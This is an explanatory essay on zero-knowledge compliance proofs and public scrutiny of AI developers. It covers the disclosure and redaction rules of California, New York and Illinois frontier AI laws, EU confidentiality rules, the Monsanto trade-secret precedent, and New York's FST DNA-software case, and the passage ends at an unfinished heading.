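# Privacy-preserving compliance proofs and public scrutiny of AI developers

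## What a compliance proof shows and what it hides

A compliance proof is evidence, from cryptography or sealed hardware, that a hidden system meets a stated rule. An AI company could use one to show a regulator that its model passed a safety test without revealing the model, data or methods. Cryptographers developed the underlying mathematics in the 1980s, and its first large practical use was in blockchains, where it hides payment details. People who work on AI oversight became interested more recently. Speakers at the AViD Workshop 2026, a meeting on the assurance and verification of AI development, spent a day on ways to check AI systems without unrestricted access to their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

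A regulator that verifies such a proof learns that a model it has never seen passed a test. The secrecy may protect the privacy of people whose conversations were used in the test, and it keeps rivals from copying the company's model. It also keeps the regulator, and everyone who depends on the regulator, from examining anything beyond the test result.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short value computed from a hidden file so that nobody can later change the file without detection. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article on automated decisions, compares it to a document in a sealed envelope. The party that holds a file *m* picks a random key *r*, computes *c* = COM(*m*, *r*) with a public algorithm, and publishes *c*. The algorithm must make it infeasible to work out *m* from *c*, and infeasible for the holder to find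 a different file and key that give the same *c*. If a court later orders the holder to reveal the file, the holder hands over *m* and *r*, and anyone who has them can recompute *c* and compare it with the published value.

A commitment alone does not prove anything about its contents. They could be gibberish, and an observer would find out only when the commitment is opened. A zero-knowledge proof lets the party that holds the secret (the prover) convince another party (the verifier) that a statement about the secret is true, without revealing anything else.

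*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) sets out three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifier rejects it even when the prover cheats, except with a probability small enough to ignore. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true, even if the verifier cheats. Formally, a proof has this last property if the verifier could have generated everything it saw without interacting with the prover.

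It is hard to believe that these can hold together until one has seen it done. One classic method turns the claim into a coloring puzzle. For any program that checks a claim, there is a public recipe that produces a network of dots and lines. If the prover's secret would make the program accept, the prover can color the dots with three colors so that no line joins two dots of the same color. If no such secret exists, no such coloring exists either. Then the rounds begin:

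1. The prover shuffles the three colors at random and sends the verifier a separate commitment to the color of each dot.
2. The verifier picks one line at random.
3. The prover opens the two commitments at the ends of that line. If the colors match, the verifier rejects. If they differ, both sides start again with a fresh shuffle.

A prover without a valid coloring has at least one bad line. With *n* lines, the verifier catches a cheating prover in each round with probability at least 1/*n*, so the prover escapes detection for *k* rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*. For 1,000 lines and 20,000 rounds, that is about two in a billion. The verifier sees only pairs of different colors in random order, which it could have generated itself. Practical systems use much faster constructions.

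In this back-and-forth, the verifier believes the result because it picked the lines itself. Someone who reads the transcript afterward cannot know whether the two sides agreed on the lines beforehand, so the proof convinces only that verifier, and everyone else has to take its word. Cryptographers also have noninteractive versions, called publicly checkable proofs, in which the prover posts one message that anyone can verify at any time. These usually need a random starting value, and all sides must trust that nobody rigged it. A regulator may not care much which kind of proof it gets, but a journalist should, because outsiders can verify only the publicly checkable kind for themselves.

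### Enclaves and attestation

Sealed hardware can serve a similar purpose. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs code on data which the machine's owner should be unable to see or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip computes and signs a fingerprint of the code running in the enclave, and a checker compares that fingerprint with the one it expected. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, notes that attestation shows that a computation took place inside a measured environment but does not prove the computation mathematically. Its example is Google's Private AI Compute, which gives a machine its credentials only after the machine's attestation matches "internal reference values". Google can check its own machines against these internal values, but an outsider would need a published list.

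Anyone who relies on attestation also relies on the chip maker to have built the seal well and kept the signing keys private. If a key leaks, whoever obtains it can sign a false statement that looks exactly like a true one.

Some checks need a trusted signer in any case. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, studied claims whose truth depends on an outside source of answers, such as a physician's judgment or a laboratory test. In one of their examples, a verifier who wants to ask a laboratory whether a secret drug molecule binds to its target has to submit the molecule, so it is no longer secret. Working in a standard model where the outside source gives fixed but random answers, they proved that no zero-knowledge method can cover every such claim, even if the verifier may work far longer than the original computation took. If the source signs its answers,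 however, the prover can collect them and prove in zero knowledge that they support the claim. The signer can be the physician, the laboratory or trusted hardware, but it sees every query, and everyone has to trust it to sign honestly. An AI test has the same problem whenever a person has to grade the answers.

### An invented example: 950 correct answers out of 1,000

In a hypothetical case with no human graders, a developer has a model in a file and publishes a commitment to it. The developer and a regulator then agree on 1,000 public questions, an answer key and a program that runs the model on each question and counts the answers that match the key. The commitment comes first because a developer that saw the questions before committing could have trained the model on them. The program outputs 1 if at least 950 answers match, and 0 otherwise. This program is the audit function, the exact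 test whose result a compliance proof certifies. The developer runs it in private and publishes a proof that it knows a file that matches the commitment and makes the audit function output 1.

The regulator learns only that the committed file scored 950 or more, not whether the score was 951 or 999, or which questions the model missed. If 50 of the questions concern drug doses for children, the model can get all of them wrong and the regulator will see the same valid proof.

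A rival learns the same fact and can do little with it, though how little depends on the proof system. The introduction to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), a system for proving what a model computed, describes proofs in the field that can hide the weights, the input data and even the model's architecture. If a system leaves the architecture visible, the rival also sees the model's design.

A user learns from the proof that some model file at the company passed, but not whether that file produces the answers in the company's app. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*: customers of a cloud service have no guarantee that the intended model produced the reply.

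A journalist can run the verification software and confirm the regulator's finding without trusting the regulator, which is more than most reporting on AI companies can rely on. But the journalist cannot test the committed file on a 1,001st question or find out how many earlier versions failed. The proof provides no outside examination, meaning inspection by journalists, researchers, litigants or citizens who may ask questions nobody set in advance. If the developer had made the proof for the regulator alone, the rival, the user and the journalist would know only what the regulator chose to announce.

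A compliance proof does not by itself show whether the model it covers is the one in use. Bamberger and colleagues stress that a zero-knowledge proof gives no assurance that the hidden data is the object in dispute, and that an auditor, a contract or a court order has to establish that link. For AI, cryptography can supply part of it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, describes a proof that accompanies each answer and ties it to the committed model, which requires extra computation.

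A compliance proof does not show whether the test's questions were good, and cryptography cannot help with that. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that proving an agency followed its rule does not make the rule good policy. A developer that offers a valid proof of passing a weak test is engaged in compliance theater, which satisfies the certifier without showing that the rule has achieved its purpose.

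### Four kinds of secret

A commitment hides a medical record and a forged invoice equally well. In the example, the same seal could cover at least four sorts of material:

- **Users' data.** If the questions had come from real conversations, hiding them would protect the people who wrote them.
- **Trade secrets.** A trade secret is information that its owner keeps secret and that has commercial value because it is secret. The weights and the training recipe would normally count.
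- **Information dangerous if released.** A test of what a model knows about pathogens may have correct answers that nobody should print.
- **Evidence of misconduct.** This might be a folder of pirated books in the training data, or the record of forty failed versions before the one that passed.

Writers on the subject often treat a company's interest in secrecy and its users' interest in privacy as the same interest. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which proposes zero-knowledge audits of AI software, describes regulators who want transparency and organizations that fear for their "proprietary or privacy-sensitive assets". That phrase groups the two interests together, but a user who wants their chat logs kept private may well want the company to publish its training recipe.

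One file can hold several kinds of secret at once, which is a harder problem. Bamberger and colleagues describe how the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, keeps its selection criteria secret because tax cheats would otherwise work around them. In 2013 a Treasury inspector general found that the agency had been singling out applicants for tax-exempt status partly by words in their names, such as "tea party". The keyword list was a plausible official secret and also evidence of possible bias. Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, in *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, examine a similar conflict over secret police software, which may stop working once criminals understand it but which defendants have a right to challenge.

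For the tax agency, Bamberger and colleagues suggest that a review board publish a certification procedure, perhaps with limits on keywords or a trial run on sample cases to detect bias. Each audit would then come with a proof that a certified algorithm had selected it. This would guard against misconduct, but only the kinds the board anticipated.

### The verification dilemma

Bamberger and colleagues, including Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, call this problem a verification dilemma. A party that needs to prove one fact must either disclose far more than that fact, or disclose nothing and lose the deal, the lawsuit or the public's trust. Their first example is TargetSmart, a data firm that works for Democratic campaigns. According to its 2018 complaint, TargetSmart showed its source code and client information to an investment firm that had expressed interest in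 a deal. The investment firm was representing TargetSmart's chief competitor and allegedly passed the material on. A nondisclosure agreement gave TargetSmart grounds to sue but could not undo the disclosure. A zero-knowledge proof would let a firm in that position prove the agreed facts without revealing its code.

Kroll and colleagues had proposed the same tools five years earlier, but their concern was whether an authority applies one rule to everybody. The authority publishes commitments to its decision policy, the data in a particular case and the outcome, then proves that the policy applied to the data gives that outcome. It can prove further properties too, for instance that a credit score would have been the same had the applicant's gender been different. If someone challenges the decision, a court can compel the authority to reveal what it committed to, so the secrecy lasts only until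 a court has reason to end it. The same mathematics can support a very different arrangement. In the trade-secret lawsuits that Bamberger and colleagues discuss, its appeal is that neither the opponent nor the court ever needs to see the secret.

### What would have come out anyway

One view is that compliance proofs entrench secrecy. Once a company can show a valid certificate, requests to look inside the company start to seem unreasonable. Outsiders then get answers only to the questions that the company and its regulator agreed on, and anything nobody thought to test for stays hidden.

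The opposing view is that proofs create checks where there were none. Kroll, in a talk also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, observed that people rarely, if ever, review real decisions. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* deals with court-approved surveillance, which must stay secret from its targets. It proposes that judges, police and companies publish commitments to each surveillance action, prove that their conduct is consistent, and jointly compute overall statistics. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to rules that are themselves classified. In both cases, the public would not have had access to the files anyway.

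Much of this dispute is about the disclosure baseline, meaning what would be revealed, and to whom, without the compliance proof. In the example of the 950 correct answers, if the law would otherwise have made the developer publish its results question by question, the proof deprives everyone of information, including what the results showed about children's drug doses. If the regulator would otherwise have sent inspectors under a duty of confidence, the regulator loses information, while the journalist, who would have seen nothing, gains a fact. If the developer would otherwise have disclosed nothing, the proof is an improvement for everyone, at least at first.

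The baseline is a guess about events that did not happen, and the party best placed to make it is usually the secret-holder, who Bamberger and colleagues warn may overclaim. The baseline can also shift, since a regulator that has accepted certificates for some years may find it awkward to ask for the files. Kroll and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could settle the matter by mandating these tools, or by requiring anyone who doesn't use them to disclose code and inputs, at least to the courts. Developers under such a law would have a strong reason to choose the proof, and the dispute would then be over who writes the audit function.

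## What AI laws already let developers withhold

As of December 2026, the baseline disclosure rules for companies that build the largest AI models come mostly from three state laws: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, whose current text comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three cover "frontier" models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) and share most of their wording. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats them as a national standard in practice, because no large developer will stay out of all three states.

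Only California's law is in force so far. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, signed the amendment that replaced it in March 2026. The Illinois governor signed that state's law on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*.

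| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (safety framework and audits: January 1, 2028) |
| Usual deadline for telling the state about a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Mandatory yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Express right of state officials to unredacted documents | No | No | No |
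| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### What the public gets

A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

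Each new model also needs a transparency report. Much of it is basic information, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. Outsiders will care more about these summaries. Illinois calls for them in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims".

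The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A model has to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and in one of a few listed ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from its developer's control. The hypothetical developer whose model may have failed every question on children's drug doses would not have to publish anything about that test under any of the three laws. A compliance proof about the test would therefore not replace any disclosure they require.

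Developers give other information to the state but not to the public. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, as are reports of serious incidents. The legislature said that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. The public instead gets an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

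### Who can read under the redactions

All three laws let a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

None of the laws expressly gives state officials a right to read the redacted text. An attorney general investigating a violation may be able to demand it under general powers, but would first need grounds for suspicion, and those grounds may be in the redacted text. A court can order a company to hand over secrets in a lawsuit, as courts have done with forensic source code and users' chat logs. These laws leave little room for such lawsuits, because New York and Illinois expressly give private parties no right to sue under their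 acts, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines.

Illinois will, however, require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies this duty as the first of its kind in the United States. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on company premises, and may forbid copying and restrict note-taking.

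The auditor then writes a report that covers:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for them
- the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- who took part, and any conflicts of interest.

This report goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for access to the report, they again get the redacted version. Another clause, however, exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from records requests, so the drafters seem to have thought the state might end up with one. The act doesn't require the developer to provide it, so the auditor, a private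 firm that the developer picks and pays, may read more than the attorney general.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, describes two California measures from 2026 that set standards for AI auditors and create a registry they must join, and a Virginia law that orders a study of licensing. SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

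### Europe tells the regulator more

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, which they may redact only where national security law requires it. They have to publish summaries of these documents only as far as this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The Act itself also requires developers to publish a summary of their training content.

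Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including the full documents, trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only data strictly necessary for their task and must delete it once they no longer need it. Trade secret protection has exceptions, taken from an earlier EU directive, for press freedom and for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

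In California, developers can redact parts of the frameworks they publish, and the state generally sees the same redacted version as the public. EU officials can read the full framework but generally may not disclose the redacted passages to the public.

### Redactions that nobody tests

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025), a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, criticized the bills then pending in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. The article appeared two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. Hattingh starts from the premise that an AI company could claim many things as trade secrets, including its training data, its knowledge of what does not work, and the mere fact that it is pursuing a certain capability.

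A redaction can therefore be lawful and still defeat the purpose of the document. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and efficient safety test that a rival could copy once it knew the basic premise. The developer could redact the whole test, and readers could not judge whether it was any good. Other redactions would not survive a legal challenge, but courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when someone litigates the question. Until then the company's claim stands, and the company has an incentive to claim too much.

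Hattingh accepts that there are good reasons for secrecy. A company that pays to develop a technique loses its advantage if competitors can read about it. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them, and a precise account of what a model can reveal about pathogens could help someone make one. But the laws already protect cybersecurity, public safety and national security under separate headings, so limiting the trade-secret ground for withholding information would keep the defenses against theft and misuse and weaken only the protection of commercial interests. Those interests still matter, because a company has less reason to invent a better safety test if its rivals will get it free, although everyone else would benefit if they did.

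Hattingh proposes two changes. The more important is a public-interest exception, which would bar a company from redacting information as a trade secret if the public needs it in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or the company's measures against them. The law could still name particular items, such as model weights, that companies may redact.

The other is a procedure for testing redactions. The developer would send the attorney general its claimed redactions and the reasons for them. If the attorney general challenged them, the developer would get a hearing and could suggest another way to make a satisfactory disclosure. A revised document would then be released. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already make companies defend their secrecy claims if challenged, and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

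### Monsanto's pesticide data

Hattingh also worries that generous protection now could make stricter rules unconstitutional, or at least expensive, later. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. If a state lets developers keep safety information secret for a decade and then orders them to publish it, they may argue that the state has taken their property.

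The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. To sell a pesticide, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit data on its safety. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to disclose much of that data, and Monsanto sued. The Court reasoned as follows:

1. Trade secrets can be property. State law recognized Monsanto's secrets as property, and the core of such a right is the power to keep others out, which disclosure destroys.
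2. Whether disclosure amounts to a taking depended here on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it submitted the data.
3. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute had promised to keep trade secrets confidential. Monsanto could rely on that promise, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking.
4. After the 1978 change, Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose its data and submitted it anyway, in exchange for the right to sell its products. It had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, so disclosure took nothing. The same was true of data from before October 1972, when the law contained no such promise and pesticides were already a heavily regulated business.
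5. The disclosure served a public purpose, so the remedy for any taking was money. Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal government but could not block the law.

Hattingh writes that the Court "struck down" part of the law, but the fifth step left the statute in force. On this reasoning, a state that forces an AI company to disclose its secrets risks having to compensate the company, not having its law blocked. If a secret is worth billions of dollars, the compensation may deter the state almost as much as losing the law would.

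In 2002 a federal appeals court went further, invalidating a law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products when that might reduce risks to public health. No one had promised Philip Morris secrecy. According to Hattingh, the court found that the company still had a reasonable expectation of secrecy because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. If AI developers' redactions went unchallenged for ten years, that could look like a similar tradition.

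The threat seems real but limited. Monsanto's strongest claim concerned files it had already handed over under a promise. A new AI law could be limited to future models, whose developers would be free to accept or refuse its terms, as Monsanto was after 1978. But the secret technique may predate the law that exposes it, and a court may doubt that permission to sell a product is a benefit the state can trade for secrets. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins that way, and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a frontier model more like pesticides or more like raisins. Statutes that refer to 50 deaths and biological weapons should help a state argue that the model is more like pesticides.

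### What changed before the laws passed

None of the three enacted laws includes either of Hattingh's remedies, a public-interest exception and a procedure for contesting a redaction. Hattingh noted that New York's bill let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request the unredacted document, but the 2026 amendment repealed that text and created no equivalent right.

Illinois partly addressed one criticism by having its audit cover the whole section of the law that contains the redaction rule. The auditor sees the unredacted text and could therefore list an unjustified redaction as a deviation. Hattingh had considered a draft version of this idea and doubted that private auditors, chosen by the developer and busy with much else, would have the interest or expertise to judge trade-secret claims. The developer can also redact the report in which the auditor would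 list the deviation.

Fines are another possible check. All three states can fine a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and an unnecessary redaction arguably makes a document noncompliant. The attorney general would have to learn of the redaction, most likely from an employee. California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report violations to the attorney general. New York's amended act has no equivalent clause.

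New York's act authorizes the new oversight office to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including a duty to send the office the frameworks themselves. New York may not have intended this, but because the act gives developers notice of that power, they will find it harder to argue later that they expected the disclosure rules to stay the same.

### Secrecy on the government's side

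Federal oversight is voluntary, and the public can see even less of it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The administration then wrote a framework for these reviews but did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on September 9, urged the president to release it. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still refusing.

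This differs from a redacted company document because the test itself is withheld. Outsiders can argue about a public test when a developer hides its model, but they would learn almost nothing from even a flawless proof that a model had passed a test they cannot see.

At the end of September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some. By the end of 2026, each company is to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor to check the safety of its models, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum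 standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments is to publish their findings. Outside checks can be more open. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, including the weaknesses it found.

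### Would a proof replace a disclosure or a redaction?

Suppose a developer blacks out the part of its framework that contains its test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Readers see a one-sentence reason for the redaction and, in the transparency report, the developer's summary that the model stayed below the danger threshold.

A compliance proof could improve on that. The developer could publish a commitment to each redacted passage with almost no effort, so that an attorney general who obtained the file four years later could tell whether anyone had rewritten it. If the test needed no human graders, the developer could also prove that the committed test, run on the committed model, gave a result below the committed threshold. The public would know more than it does now, and the developer could still withhold everything the law allows.

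But the same proof could also replace the summary of assessments and results that SB 53 requires from large developers. A legislature that wanted to cut paperwork might accept a certificate instead. Readers would then lose their only account of what the company tested and found. The European regulator could lose more, because the AI Office now receives full reports from the companies that signed the code. Developers could argue under Article 78, which lets officials request only what is strictly necessary, that officials don't need the documents if a proof answers their question.

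A proof also cannot establish whether a redaction was justified. Someone with authority still has to read the passage, because deciding whether secrecy is "necessary" to protect a trade secret is a legal judgment that nobody can write as an audit function. Hattingh's procedure would provide that reader, but it would also let the developer propose another way to inform the public, and a developer with a valid proof would surely propose the proof. That might be a fair substitute if the dispute is over whether a score fell below a threshold, but it would be a poor one if the dispute is over whether the test was any good.

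*Monsanto* is another reason to settle the terms early. If a state accepts proofs in place of documents for years without reserving the right to ask for more, it may create the expectation of secrecy that Hattingh fears. A law that lets a proof replace a redacted passage should reserve from the start the state's right to demand that passage.

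## New York's secret DNA program and the zero-knowledge alternative

The frontier AI laws are too new to show what happens when official secrecy hides a mistake, but New York court records describe an older case in detail. The city's medical examiner changed its DNA program without telling the regulators who had approved it, and for five years let nobody outside read the code. Bamberger and colleagues later designed a zero-knowledge protocol for such programs, so we can ask what a proof would have revealed.

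### Weighing a DNA mixture

A gun that several people have handled may carry a mixture of DNA that no analyst can separate into individual profiles. The medical examiner's laboratory began developing the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2008 to measure how strongly such a mixture points to a suspect. The program's output is a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(*E* | *H*p) / Pr(*E* | *H*d)

Here *E* is the DNA data from the sample, *H*p is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the mixture, and *H*d is the defense's hypothesis that an unknown person did instead. FST computes a ratio at each of 15 locations on the genome and multiplies the ratios. A result above 1 supports the prosecution, and a result below 1 supports the defense. The laboratory called a result over 1,000 "very strong" support.

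### Approval without the code

Between November 2009 and October 2010, the laboratory presented FST four times to the DNA Subcommittee, a panel of scientists whose recommendations bind the state's Commission on Forensic Science. According to *People v Burrus* (2023), a decision of the trial-level Supreme Court in Kings County, the panel received the statistical methods, the user manual and the test results. In one test, the laboratory made more than half a million comparisons with people whose DNA was not in the sample, and FST wrongly favored the prosecution in 163 of them, or 0.03%. The subcommittee recommended approval in October 2010, and the commission approved FST in December.

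The subcommittee had voted unanimously for FST without access to its source code, and the laboratory went on to use the program in about 1,350 cases, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* and an earlier ProPublica article. One member, the population geneticist Ranajit Chakraborty, later testified for the defense that FST was flawed. He had voted yes because he thought that once the program was open to the public, "if there is a flaw, it will come out," according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States of America v. Dean Jones*, on FindLaw.

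The laboratory called FST proprietary and refused to give defense lawyers the source code, or even a working copy that their experts could test.

### The change in 2011

Casework with FST began on April 7, 2011. The next day somebody noticed a case with a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because probabilities cannot be negative, and the laboratory took the program offline. It found that a programmer making unrelated changes, some of them cosmetic, had accidentally deleted a couple of words from a line of code. The laboratory restored the earlier code and also added a new function, which became the subject of the later dispute.

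DNA at each location comes in several variants, some much more common than others. For each of four populations, the new function adds up the frequencies of the variants found in the sample at a location. If the total reaches 97% in any population, the program ignores that location. The laboratory reasoned that such a location was uninformative because almost anyone could have contributed the DNA found there.

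The exception is a suspect with a rare variant that is missing from the sample. Suppose 14 locations give a combined ratio of 300, and the fifteenth gives 0.2 because the variant is missing. The ratio for all 15 is 60, which the laboratory would call "moderate" support for the prosecution. If the program drops the fifteenth location, the ratio is 300, or "strong" support. In other cases the dropped location would have counted against the suspect.

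The laboratory ran what it called a performance check and resumed casework in June or July (accounts differ). It did not repeat the full validation study or tell the commission. Eugene Lien, an assistant director at the laboratory, said in 2017 that the laboratory did not have to submit the modification because it "did not affect the methodology of the program" (quoted in Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019, *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*).

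### How the code came out

The code was opened through *United States v. Johnson* (No. 1:15-cr-00565), a case in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Police had found two guns stuffed in socks in the apartment of Kevin Johnson's ex-girlfriend. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for Johnson's DNA on one gun and 66 million on the other.

On July 6, 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order the laboratory to hand its code to the defense. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that Caproni considered the code relevant at least to a pretrial hearing on the expert evidence. According to Bamberger and colleagues, she also held that the laboratory had no legitimate proprietary interest in withholding the code. A protective order barred the defense from sharing or discussing what it saw.

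Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defense, read the code and found the function that drops locations. The public could see only heavily redacted versions of his findings. Johnson pleaded guilty and received 28 months in prison.

In July 2017 ProPublica asked for the code under public records law. The medical examiner's office refused, this time saying that disclosure would make its computer systems less secure. On September 25 ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the protective order. The laboratory did not oppose the motion, Caproni granted it in October, and ProPublica published the code.

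Outsiders could now run FST themselves. Matthews and colleagues, who include Adams and two defense lawyers, compared its results with the function switched on and off. The function dropped at least one location in 104 of the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. They then compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it, for 28,000 comparisons in all. Five of these comparisons implicated an innocent person only with the function on.

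How much the function hurt defendants is still in dispute. Matthews and colleagues concluded that it skewed results toward including innocent people, and The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) describes a serious flaw that tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Prosecution experts in *Burrus* testified that it affected the two sides about equally. The number of false matches supports them, since there were 23 whether the function was on or off. But the two sets of matches were not identical, and a defendant whose result changed had no way of knowing it.

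By the time the code was public, the laboratory had stopped using FST on new cases. The FBI had raised the number of genome locations that its national database required, and the laboratory bought a commercial program, STRmix, instead of revalidating its own. The laboratory says that FST's reliability played no part in the decision. A laboratory official testified in 2022 that the laboratory would still use FST on samples processed with the older testing kit.

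Most judges admitted FST evidence, but one New York state judge excluded it in 2014 and again in 2017. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had admitted FST results without a hearing on whether scientists accept the method (New York Appellate Digest, 2020). In July 2020, the federal appeals court upheld the use of FST in *Jones*. A New Jersey appeals court rejected FST, but the judge in *Burrus* admitted the evidence after hearing eight witnesses and considering the New Jersey ruling.

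### The protocol

Bamberger and colleagues set out their alternative in an appendix and limit it to programs that have a legitimate reason to be secret. They say that FST had no such reason, and that where secrecy is unjustified "there should be no secret at all". They have in mind programs that criminals could evade if they knew how the programs worked. A commercial developer could also try to claim a legitimate reason. The maker of TrueAllele, a rival to FST, calls its code a trade secret, although The Markup reported in 2021 that challengers had won an electronic copy to run and test.

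For a program that meets the condition, the procedure is:

1. The regulator writes a document containing the approved algorithm, *A*, and a cover letter stating that *A* passed the regulator's test.
2. The regulator signs the document digitally. Only the regulator can make the signature, using a private key, but anyone who has the document can check it with the matching public key, *V*.
3. In court, the prosecution presents the result *T* of running *A* on the case data *D*. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that there exist a document *X* and a signature *S* such that *X* contains the cover letter and the algorithm *A*, Ver(*V*, *X*, *S*) = 1 (the signature is valid), and *A*(*D*) = *T*.
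4. The court and the defendant check the proof with verification software.

They learn that an approved algorithm produced this result from this data without seeing the algorithm, but they need the data, *D*, to check the proof. A journalist would therefore need the genetic data in the case, which the suspect or the victim may have good reason to keep private.

The regulator also has to decide in how much detail to specify *A*. It could sign source code in a programming language that guarantees the same behavior on any machine, or source code plus a list of permitted software libraries. It could also sign the finished program for a particular computer, but then the laboratory would need a new approval every time it replaced the computer.

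### If the laboratory changed the program

Suppose the regulator signed FST's source code in December 2010 and the laboratory added its function the following spring. If the function drops nothing in a particular case, the old and new programs give the same answer. The prosecution can then prove that answer with the signed code, and the change makes no difference to the defendant.

When the function drops a location, the two answers will usually differ. No proof exists for the new answer, because the signed algorithm doesn't produce it. If real cases resembled the validation samples, this would have happened in about a quarter of them. The laboratory handled about five FST cases a week, so it would have met the problem almost at once.

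The defendant would not learn what had changed, and might never hear about the failed proof, since the laboratory could rerun the old program and prove that result instead. But the laboratory would then be presenting evidence from a program it had just decided to repair. To use the repaired program, it would have to go back to the regulator, which it failed to do in 2011.

### If the approved program was wrong

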